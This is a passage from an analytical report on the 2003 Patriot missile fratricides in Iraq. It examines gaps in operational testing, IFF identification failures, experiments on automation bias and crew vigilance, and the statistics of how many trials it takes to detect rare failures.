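In 2004 the Army completed the remaining objectives of the operational test in two flight tests, which DOT&E describes in its Patriot entry for that year, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. In March the Army fired two PAC-3s at a ballistic missile target, and the first destroyed it. In September it fired two more at another ballistic missile target and, almost simultaneously, a third at a cruise missile flying the same path as the cruise missile in a failed 2002 test. The missiles destroyed both targets.

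These launch problems did not cause the fratricides, in which the missiles launched and hit aircraft. The limits of the Army's testing are more relevant. DOT&E concluded that PAC-3 had proved effective in 2002 against "a limited set of threats", and that both the operational test and the war had revealed significant problems. The Army had only one flight mission simulator available in 2002, so it could test only one battery at a time. DOT&E wanted one or two more so that a whole battalion could take part. It also recommended testing during joint and coalition exercises with many different aircraft types, sensors and weapons.

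In its account, DOT&E doesn't say whether friendly aircraft flew in the 2002 tests. Under the 1996 plan, the Army intended to measure erroneous engagements in this test, which suggests that some friendly targets took part, at least simulated ones. But the Army may have dropped that measure by 2002, and a friendly symbol in a simulator would not necessarily have been realistic. In fiscal year 2006 DOT&E recommended that the Army upgrade its simulators to model IFF, which implies that the existing ones did not model it adequately.

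Probably nobody had tested Patriot against a friendly jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery. If so, an untested condition at least partly caused the Tornado accident. The Army could have tested this with one battery and one aircraft, with the aircraft's IFF switched off and the launchers unable to fire. Testing a single battery would also have resembled the situation that night, when the battery had only a weak connection to its headquarters.

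The F/A-18 shootdown would have been much harder to reproduce, because it involved batteries reinforcing one another's reports and, if Postol is right, interference between their radars. The Army would not have seen either effect by testing a single battery, however carefully.

### Failures that testers and crews had already seen

Some of the weaknesses behind the 2003 accidents were well known by then. Hawley worked on development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until it entered service in 1984. His group's early results supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because the engagement software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. At first the Army followed that view in its guidance to units.

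In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds, and its apparent success made the Army more willing to rely on it. Hawley recalls several reports of near-fratricides in that war, in which automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified tracks, though he calls the reports anecdotal and gives no number. Since no friendly aircraft was shot down, it was easy to see the incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked.

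In 1992 Hawley was working on automation for the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss. He warned the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which summarised research on how people supervise automated systems and applied it to air defence. It was not published until 2005, when the Army Research Laboratory issued a version with two co-authors. In the meantime the Army assigned less experienced soldiers to Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley says incidents like the later fratricides also occurred in operational tests during those years, but he doesn't describe them.

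After the 2003 accidents, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. That praise seems too generous. A paper about people and automation could have predicted that crews would trust a wrong label, but hardly a faulty power supply in a Tornado. Hawley claims only that his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make, not when or how often. He also has an interest in showing that he was right, and the warrant officer's remark comes from his own account. But the paper existed before the war, and the Army's inquiry later made similar criticisms of the training.

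The evidence that the military knew about the identification problem is stronger, because it comes from several organisations. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* summarises a briefing that the Army's Center for Lessons Learned prepared while the Army was still withholding details of the accidents. According to the briefing, exercises and tests in South-West Asia had shown that the percentage of aircraft positively identified "remains too low". One reason was that too many IFF challenges overloaded the transponders. Another was that some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture.

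The Army's analysts also thought that crews' skills had declined. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and they had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The briefing recommended operating the system manually, relying more on procedures such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, and avoiding having batteries operate on their own.

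Coyle, the former head of operational testing, told Government Executive that tests involving several services had revealed communications problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s. He had described some of the causes in an official report in 1995. The services used different message formats, standards and terminology, and different algorithms for deciding whether two sensors were tracking the same object. Coyle wasn't neutral, because he was criticising the Pentagon for not acting on the findings of testers like himself, but the Army's briefing and the Defense Science Board support him.

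#### Why the IFF findings should have changed the criteria

The earlier tests had shown that a friendly aircraft could easily fail to answer, and Patriot's designers could have used that finding without knowing why each reply was missing. The tests did not necessarily reveal the Tornado's fault, because the transponders in the tests were overloaded, while the Tornado's had probably lost power.

A rough calculation shows that a missing IFF reply in Iraq was weak evidence that a track was a missile. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If IFF had failed on one flight in a hundred, an invented figure, 410 friendly flights would not have answered, or about 45 for every ballistic missile. Patriot also used speed, height and other characteristics to separate aircraft from missiles, so the odds for any particular track could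 be very different. But the less reliable IFF was, the more precise those other criteria needed to be, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Coyle suggested that nobody had fixed IFF because the Pentagon did not treat it as an important programme the way it did expensive, highly visible weapons. Responsibility for IFF is also divided, because a working system needs equipment on aircraft from several services and countries, the right codes, and ground units that challenge at a reasonable rate. The Patriot office could not have fixed all of that alone, but it could have made the classification criteria less dependent on IFF.

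Other weapons besides Patriot had this problem. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY 2002*, the director, Thomas Christie, listed the failure to act on test results among the common causes of poor performance. His example was the Joint Standoff Weapon, a glide bomb. The Navy's testers had recommended analysing an error in how it estimated the wind, but nobody acted on the recommendation, and some of the bombs missed their targets in Iraq in January 2001.

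### Testing the parts together

Christie's report covers DOT&E's work up to the end of January 2003, seven weeks before the invasion of Iraq. He warned of growing pressure to send weapons to war without adequate testing. He also wrote that the services' test ranges were too limited and too poorly connected for consistent joint testing. Several ranges recorded data in incompatible formats, and he thought weapons would probably not work together if the ranges could not.

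DOT&E named four programmes that had departed from their approved test requirements that year, and Patriot was not among them. The Army may therefore have tested Patriot largely as agreed and still missed what mattered in Iraq. In that case the fault was in the approved plan, and following it more strictly would not have helped.

Among other things, a test range could not reproduce the volume of wartime air traffic. Besides the 41,000 flights, the Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries from the United States and four other countries. If every battery had been able to detect every flight, there would have been almost 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Each radar covers only one sector and has a limited range, so the real number was smaller, but the board still thought it was in the millions. A type of error too rare to appear in a trial with a few dozen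 aircraft could therefore occur more than once in a month of war.

Joint exercises are the obvious place to find such traffic, but commanders hold them to train people, and DOT&E noted that testing and training aims compete. A tester might want to repeat the same confusing approach 20 times with the IFF switched off, while a commander who has the aircraft for only a few days would probably rather practise something else.

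Judging by the inquiry into the Vincennes, Aegis crews had a similar gap in their exercises. Fogarty recommended using drones that fly like airliners, so the Navy probably did not use them routinely in 1988. It had good reason to concentrate on raids by fast missiles and aircraft, which Aegis was built to stop, but a crew could do very well in such an exercise without having to recognise an airliner.

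The Gettysburg's IFF fault, which concerned how systems worked together, suggests that joint testing of Aegis was still inadequate in 2024.

### Patriot tests since 2003

The Army was slow to adopt DOT&E's recommendations. In 2007, more than four years after the fratricides, DOT&E listed testing in large joint exercises and modelling IFF in the simulators among the few recommendations that the Army had still not resolved.

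According to DOT&E, a test of new Patriot software at White Sands between November 2009 and July 2010 was the first operational test in which a battalion headquarters saw the combined air picture from two batteries. The Army dropped a planned phase for testing interoperability with other systems, and DOT&E accepted this because the software had changed less than expected. That is a fair reason to test new features less, but interoperability had been a weakness in the old software too.

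Later tests brought more of those systems together. In a 2012 missile-defence test, Patriot exchanged information with Aegis and with THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Aegis missed its ballistic missile target, and Patriot could not engage it because the Missile Defense Agency had not set up the test to allow this. The test therefore did not include a handover from Aegis to Patriot, although DOT&E had recommended that such tests give Patriot a chance to engage missiles that got through.

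DOT&E also found that one post-war version of Patriot's software performed better than before against some threats and worse against others. An earlier successful trial is therefore weak evidence of how a newer version will perform, even against the same target.

Another major operational test began in October 2016 and continued through 2017. DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* lists sustained operations, simulator missions, an interoperability test and live firings, which made the trial much broader than testing one battery at a time. DOT&E's April 2018 report on the results is classified, so the public cannot tell whether crews engaged any friendly aircraft in the simulator.

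#### When events leave the script

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades. They were most likely when events went "off-script" and operators faced situations they had neither seen before nor trained for.

He gives no numbers, dates or descriptions, so readers cannot tell whether the problem had become rarer since 2003. He may also be counting errors that crews corrected before firing. But he was still working for the Army Research Laboratory when he wrote this, so he was in a position to know about such incidents.

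If Hawley is right, operational tests can expose this kind of failure, provided that testers allow surprises. The 1996 plan shows why a test might contain few. It required the threat to follow an approved description and crews to perform their tasks according to approved training and doctrine. Those rules make results comparable, so testers can tell whether new software is better than old, but they also make it likely that crews will face situations they have practised.

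The Army has improved Patriot training since the war. According to Hawley, trainees now practise incidents similar to those of 2003 and learn how to query the system about a doubtful track. The Army has also added oversight of engagement decisions. These changes address known failures but help less with new kinds of error, especially if crews learn the 2003 incidents as two more drills. Hawley thinks the training is still too short and that operators change jobs before they become really proficient.

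### The rules for testing autonomous weapons

According to Hawley, American air-defence systems operated for about 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control". He says nobody ever defined the term clearly and the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used Patriot. Officials could claim to satisfy it by having someone sit at the console. The law he cites bars federal agencies from supporting certain strategic missile defences that could open fire without a human decision. It does not require a test of whether the person making that decision can recognise a mistake, so it does not address the gaps in Patriot's testing.

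Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing, and further testing after changes to a system. These requirements mainly address conditions that nobody has tried, including those that new software creates. They should also encourage testing of the whole system with its operators, but a general requirement for realism doesn't provide a second simulator or large numbers of friendly aircraft.

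The directive also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts certain human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements, but the officials who review the most novel systems would not necessarily review one like Patriot.

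Enforcing such requirements takes independent testers, and DOT&E now has fewer of them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut is most likely to affect the repair of known faults, because DOT&E follows up its recommendations each year and publicly reports those the services have not carried out. It could also make joint tests harder to arrange, since they require someone to look beyond a single programme. The larger office had already struggled with both tasks, as its unanswered recommendations on Patriot show.

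## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The inquiries blamed much of what went wrong on people who trusted a wrong label or misread a correct one. But an inquiry examines a single event, and its investigators already know that the crew was mistaken. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same false information, change one thing about the display or the advice, and count how many notice the error.

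### Watching for something that rarely happens

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, emailed the Army's researchers to ask how to get Patriot crews to be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes Vane describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The classic experiment on this problem dates from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed submarines. Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second, although the jumps had not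 become any harder to see.

Mackworth's watchers had no machine to help them. Automation gives people another reason to stop looking, especially when it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people accepted more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

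Automation helps people in most of these experiments. In one laboratory comparison of three aids for a supervisory task, people did better and found the work easier with an aid than without one. But those who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from it.

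In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them what to do, usually correctly. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

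Professional pilots can make the same mistake. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, all 21 airline pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Shutting it down was not necessarily foolish, since an aircraft can fly on its other engine and a real fire could destroy it. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming towards it faces a similar choice, except that acting on a false alarm may kill someone else. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

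Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, studied a task closer to air defence, redirecting the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. While working on an interface for the missiles' controllers, she tested a simple prototype of a decision aid for choosing which missile to send to a new target. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and the test showed a potential for automation bias.

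In a later experiment on planning missile strikes, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people rely more on automation when they are short of time (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). Participants under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, but they did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Time pressure alone therefore may not explain why a crew stops checking.

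### Advice from an AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

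People who knew least about AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. People with a moderate background in AI did so in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. It was also reasonable for participants to take advice from a source described as well tested, since they could barely do the task themselves. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5.

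Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

The cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all counted trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

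This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and the adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the marks in a course.

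Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have had about

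236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice of any kind. The researchers count 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, because with only two possible answers, anyone who switched to a wrong one must have started with the right one.

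The stakes in these experiments were low, and most participants were students or members of the public. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because fear might make a real crew check more carefully or fire sooner. The frequency of errors is a clearer difference. In the aircraft surveys the advice was wrong about half the time, while an operator in service might work for months without seeing a serious mistake. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate machines, experiments with so much wrong advice probably understate how much people come to trust a machine that is nearly always right.

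### Fitting new data to the first story

The crew of the Vincennes had correct data but kept believing that an F-14 was attacking. The Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), partly to find out why this happens. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two incidents, the one involving the Vincennes and the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. The Stark's commander decided that an approaching aircraft was not a threat and did not engage it. The aircraft attacked, killing dozens of his crew. The programme therefore had to help captains avoid both kinds of mistake.

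Researchers first watched experienced Navy teams handle simulated encounters near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that in 87 per cent of the exchanges of information used to assess a situation, the teams matched what they saw to something familiar. In 12 per cent, they worked out a new explanation. Matching is fast and often correct, but it leads people to give their first match much more weight than later evidence.

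Some teams kept their first assessment of a threat throughout an exercise, regardless of new information. Others remembered a climbing aircraft as descending or attached an earlier event to the wrong track. These errors are close to those made aboard the Vincennes, but the people who made them in the exercises were experienced and faced no real missiles, which makes it harder to blame the accident on stress alone. The researchers don't report how often each error occurred, so their results do not show how likely a crew is to make one.

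### What the new displays changed

The TADMUS team designed displays to reduce how much officers had to remember, and deliberately left the decisions to people. One display plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so that an officer could see whether it had climbed or descended without remembering earlier numbers. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions that assessment required. A refined version included an arrow for rising or falling altitude, the feature Crowe had asked for after the Vincennes.

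Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the new displays on eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new ones added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Because every team worked both with and without the new displays, differences in ability between teams did not skew the comparison.

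With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the tracks that five independent experts had chosen as important, both early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for sensor data, including speed and altitude. Relying less on spoken data might have mattered a great deal on the Vincennes, where a false spoken report outweighed the correct number on a screen.

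The displays did not change how many tracks the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Both steps could provoke the other side, and Morrison and colleagues had expected a better-informed team to take them later. Some of their experts argued that this was a poor measure, because a captain who understood the situation might reasonably choose not to provoke anyone.

More importantly, the published results do not include the number of mistaken attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft. After using the display of evidence, the officers thought it would help prevent such attacks, but this was only their opinion. The measured improvement was in noticing and responding to threats, which is more relevant to the Stark than to the Vincennes. The experiment also tested the displays together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

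Training was the other half of the programme. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the programme's final experiment, which was still under way. It was designed to compare eight six-person teams that had both the new displays and training with eight that had neither. The teams included the information coordinator and identification supervisor, the two posts whose reports had misled the captain of the Vincennes. The training taught members to review their own mistakes after each exercise. Because the same teams received both the displays and the training, the comparison could not separate the effects of the two.

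### Too little trust

An operator who distrusts every label can also get people killed. Hawley's example is a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than people can handle individually. Suppose a battery has one minute to launch against 12 incoming missiles, and its operator takes ten seconds to check and authorise each shot. Even without a mistake, the operator can authorise only six launches. In automatic mode, the battery could launch against all 12 in time if it had enough interceptors.

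This is a good argument for having an automatic mode, but it depends on timing, and Hawley gives no example of a mass attack in which a crew's distrust led to deaths. The Stark case shows that holding fire can be deadly, but the ship's commander misjudged a single aircraft, for reasons other than distrust of a computer. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct identification of an airliner, but according to the Navy's inquiry, Aegis had not identified the plane as an airliner.

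How much a crew should trust the system therefore depends on the battle, as the Defense Science Board implied when it criticized Patriot's role in Iraq. A crew cannot learn which kind of battle it is in from a fixed instruction to trust or doubt the system.

### Testing the crew with the machine

The share of friendly aircraft that a system would wrongly engage depends on how often the machine labels a friendly aircraft hostile and how often the crew accepts that label. In an invented example, if the machine mislabels 2 per cent of friendly aircraft and the crew accepts one false label in five, the system would engage 0.4 per cent of friendly aircraft. If engineers then halve the machine's error rate to 1 per cent, but the crew comes to trust it so much that it accepts two false labels in five, the share is still 0.4 per cent, even though a trial of the machine alone would show a great improvement.

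A successful test may itself increase a crew's trust in a system. Cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the source of the advice had supposedly been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The researchers' figures for how often cadets switched overall are inconsistent, so the difference is more informative than the exact rates. Trusting a system more because it has been tested is sensible only if the tests covered the situation the crew is in.

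Testing the machine alone leaves out the crew, who are part of the system in combat. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that operators need to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know what is happening around them, and be able to question what the system tells them. Testers could measure all three by giving a typical crew some false labels among many correct ones and recording which false labels the crew catches, how long it takes, and how many real attacks get through while it checks. They would need to repeat the test when new software changes the machine's reliability, because the crew's habits would probably change too.

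Boredom is harder to reproduce, because a crew that comes to a test range for an afternoon knows something is about to happen and will probably be more alert than a crew at the end of a long, quiet watch. Testers could hide false labels in ordinary training shifts, with the launchers disabled, but only rarely, or crews would start to expect them.

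## How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

A short trial can miss a rare failure even when the conditions are realistic and the crew is typical. The chance of missing it is easy to calculate, and the figures from Iraq are good enough to estimate how large a trial of Patriot would have been needed to catch the failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

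(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 trials without a failure. By the same rule, testers need about 3N trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in N uses.

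The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for groups of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for very small numbers.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk rather than a best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a better estimate after n trials without a failure. In one example, a hospital estimates that feeding tubes cause a serious complication 4 times in 1,000, changes its procedure and then inserts 125 tubes without one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 24 in 1,000, while their formula gives 3.2 in 1,000, which they take as a sign of improvement. But even if the change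 had made no difference, the hospital would have had about a 61 per cent chance of completing 125 insertions without a serious complication. Their estimate may be useful for comparing two treatments, but it is weak evidence that either is safe.

A worst case can also mislead planners who use it in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution may backfire, and that analysts should use what they already know about a risk as well as a test record with no failures. For Patriot, that would have included IFF's poor performance in exercises.

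### The war as a trial

The invasion of Iraq tested Patriot among far more friendly aircraft than any test range could. The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counts 41,404 sorties in 720 hours, excluding special forces and Army helicopters. The Defense Science Board used the round figure of 41,000. Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties.

If the true rate was 1 such loss in 20,500 sorties, then by the rule of three, testers would need about 61,500 sorties like those of the war to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The table gives the chance for smaller trials at the same rate.

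| Representative sorties | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| 41,000 | 86% |
| 61,500 | 95% |

A trial of 1,000 sorties would have been enormous for Patriot's test programme, and it would still have missed the problem 19 times out of 20. Even a second war of the same size would have had about a 14 per cent chance of passing without a loss.

Two events are too few to fix a rate precisely. The standard 95 per cent range for a count of two is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could have been between 1 in 5,700 sorties and 1 in 170,000. The trial would then need between 17,000 and half a million sorties. The two shootdowns also had different causes. If each kind of accident happens once in 41,000 sorties, testers would need 123,000 sorties to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one like the Tornado's.

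Some sorties were also more at risk than others. By the US Air Force's figures, tankers and transport aircraft flew about 40 per cent of the sorties, and they probably look less like missiles than fast jets do. Fighters and strike jets, which included both lost aircraft, flew about 20,200. Counting only these sorties doubles the loss rate to about 1 in 10,000 and shrinks the trial to about 30,000 sorties, which is still far too many.

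Each trial could instead be one possible observation of a friendly aircraft by a battery. The Defense Science Board put the number of these in the millions. If there were two million, Patriot made one fatal mistake per million observations, and testers would need three million observations. They could collect these faster by placing many batteries under each aircraft, but 50 batteries watching one jet with a dead transponder are not 50 independent trials, because if one battery makes a mistake about the jet, the others are likely to make it too.

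### Testing the rare condition on purpose

Testers can create a rare condition, for example by switching off a friendly jet's IFF, rather than wait for it to arise by chance.

Suppose that 1 sortie in 1,000 flew with its IFF silent. This figure is invented, since no published source gives the real one. The war would then have included 41 such sorties, and a Patriot shot down one of them, the Tornado. At a rate of 1 in 41, the rule of three gives 3 × 41 = 123 trials. About 120 approaches with IFF switched off would therefore probably have revealed the problem, whereas revealing it with ordinary sorties would have taken about 123,000.

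The gain depends entirely on how rare the silent sorties were.

| Share of sorties with silent IFF (invented) | Silent sorties in the war | Trials needed with IFF off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 1,230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 123 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 11 |

If silent aircraft were common, most of them survived, so silence alone was not very dangerous. Testers would then have to add another condition, such as a descent towards the battery, to make the failure frequent enough to see.

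The trials would also have to be independent. If one jet makes 120 identical passes over the same battery on the same afternoon, the software will probably respond much the same each time, and the crew will soon work out what the test is about. Varying the crews, speeds and angles of approach would make the result more informative.

Targeted testing finds a failure but doesn't measure how often it will happen in use. If Patriot engages 3 of 120 friendly aircraft with silent IFF in tests, the Army has learned that Patriot's criteria are dangerous. To predict losses in a war, the Army would also have to know how many friendly aircraft will fly with silent IFF.

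The method works only for conditions that someone thinks to create. Switching off a transponder would probably not have reproduced the F/A-18 shootdown. If interference between radars caused it, testers would have had to suspect that problem before they could test for it.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A very low error rate can still make a large share of a weapon's engagements wrong, if friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. In Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Let f be the chance that it engages a friendly sortie by mistake. In 41,000 sorties it would make about 41,000 × f wrong engagements, and the share of all its engagements that were wrong would be

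41,000f ÷ (41,000f + 9).

| Friendly sorties engaged by mistake | Expected number in the war | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

A system that spared 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties would have shot down about 41 aircraft, more than four for each of the nine enemy missiles in this calculation. Patriot did much better, yet 2 of its 11 targets were friendly. Iraq launched 19 surface-to-surface missiles by the US Air Force's count, but Patriot did not need to stop them all. If it had engaged all 19, the two friendly aircraft would still have been about 10 per cent of its targets.

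A test with a more even mixture of missiles and friendly aircraft would hide the problem. In a trial with 100 of each, a system that wrongly engages 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of engaging none of them. The Army could then field a weapon that had a perfect score in testing but would destroy dozens of friendly aircraft in a war like that of 2003.

Requiring stronger evidence before each shot would reduce these errors but might also let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board notes that the coalition feared chemical warheads and so wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude, which left less time to gather evidence.

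### When the target is beyond the reach of testing

Patriot's error rate was low enough to be hard to detect in a trial, but high compared with what engineers allow in the software that flies an airliner. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined whether testing could ever confirm that such software is safe enough. They took a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1,141,550 years of testing with one copy of the system. It would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

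Engineers usually find a fault, repair it and test again. Butler and Finelli tried to estimate final reliability from how quickly a program improves during this process, using data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as the programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The most favourable of the six programs would need 45,000 years.

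Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability about 3p², so versions that each fail once in a million inputs would give a system that fails about three times in a trillion. But people find the same parts of a problem difficult and may make the same mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if the failures were independent.

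Testing cannot show whether rarer failures are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Even so, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar argument in the same year. Suppose testers begin with no idea of a system's failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will survive another s hours is t ÷ (t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence in a ten-hour mission, the testers need 990 hours without a failure, which is practical. For a one-in-a-billion risk of failure in a single hour, they need about a billion hours. Littlewood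 and Strigini thought that evidence of good engineering could help, but not enough to replace that much testing.

These results do not rule out all measurement. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for software that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. The exception does not cover flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

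Testing can measure a failure rate like 1 in 20,500, but it takes tens of thousands of flights. The obstacle for Patriot in 2003 was the cost of those flights, rather than a need for hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

Even Butler and Finelli's calculation leaves out part of the problem, because they count a program as correct if it meets its specification. By that measure, Patriot's classification of the Tornado could count as a success, and more testing would not help if the testers marked that classification as correct.

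### Stress tests, simulation and proof

Engineers can learn more from each test or replace some tests with reasoning, but each method requires an assumption that ordinary flying does not.

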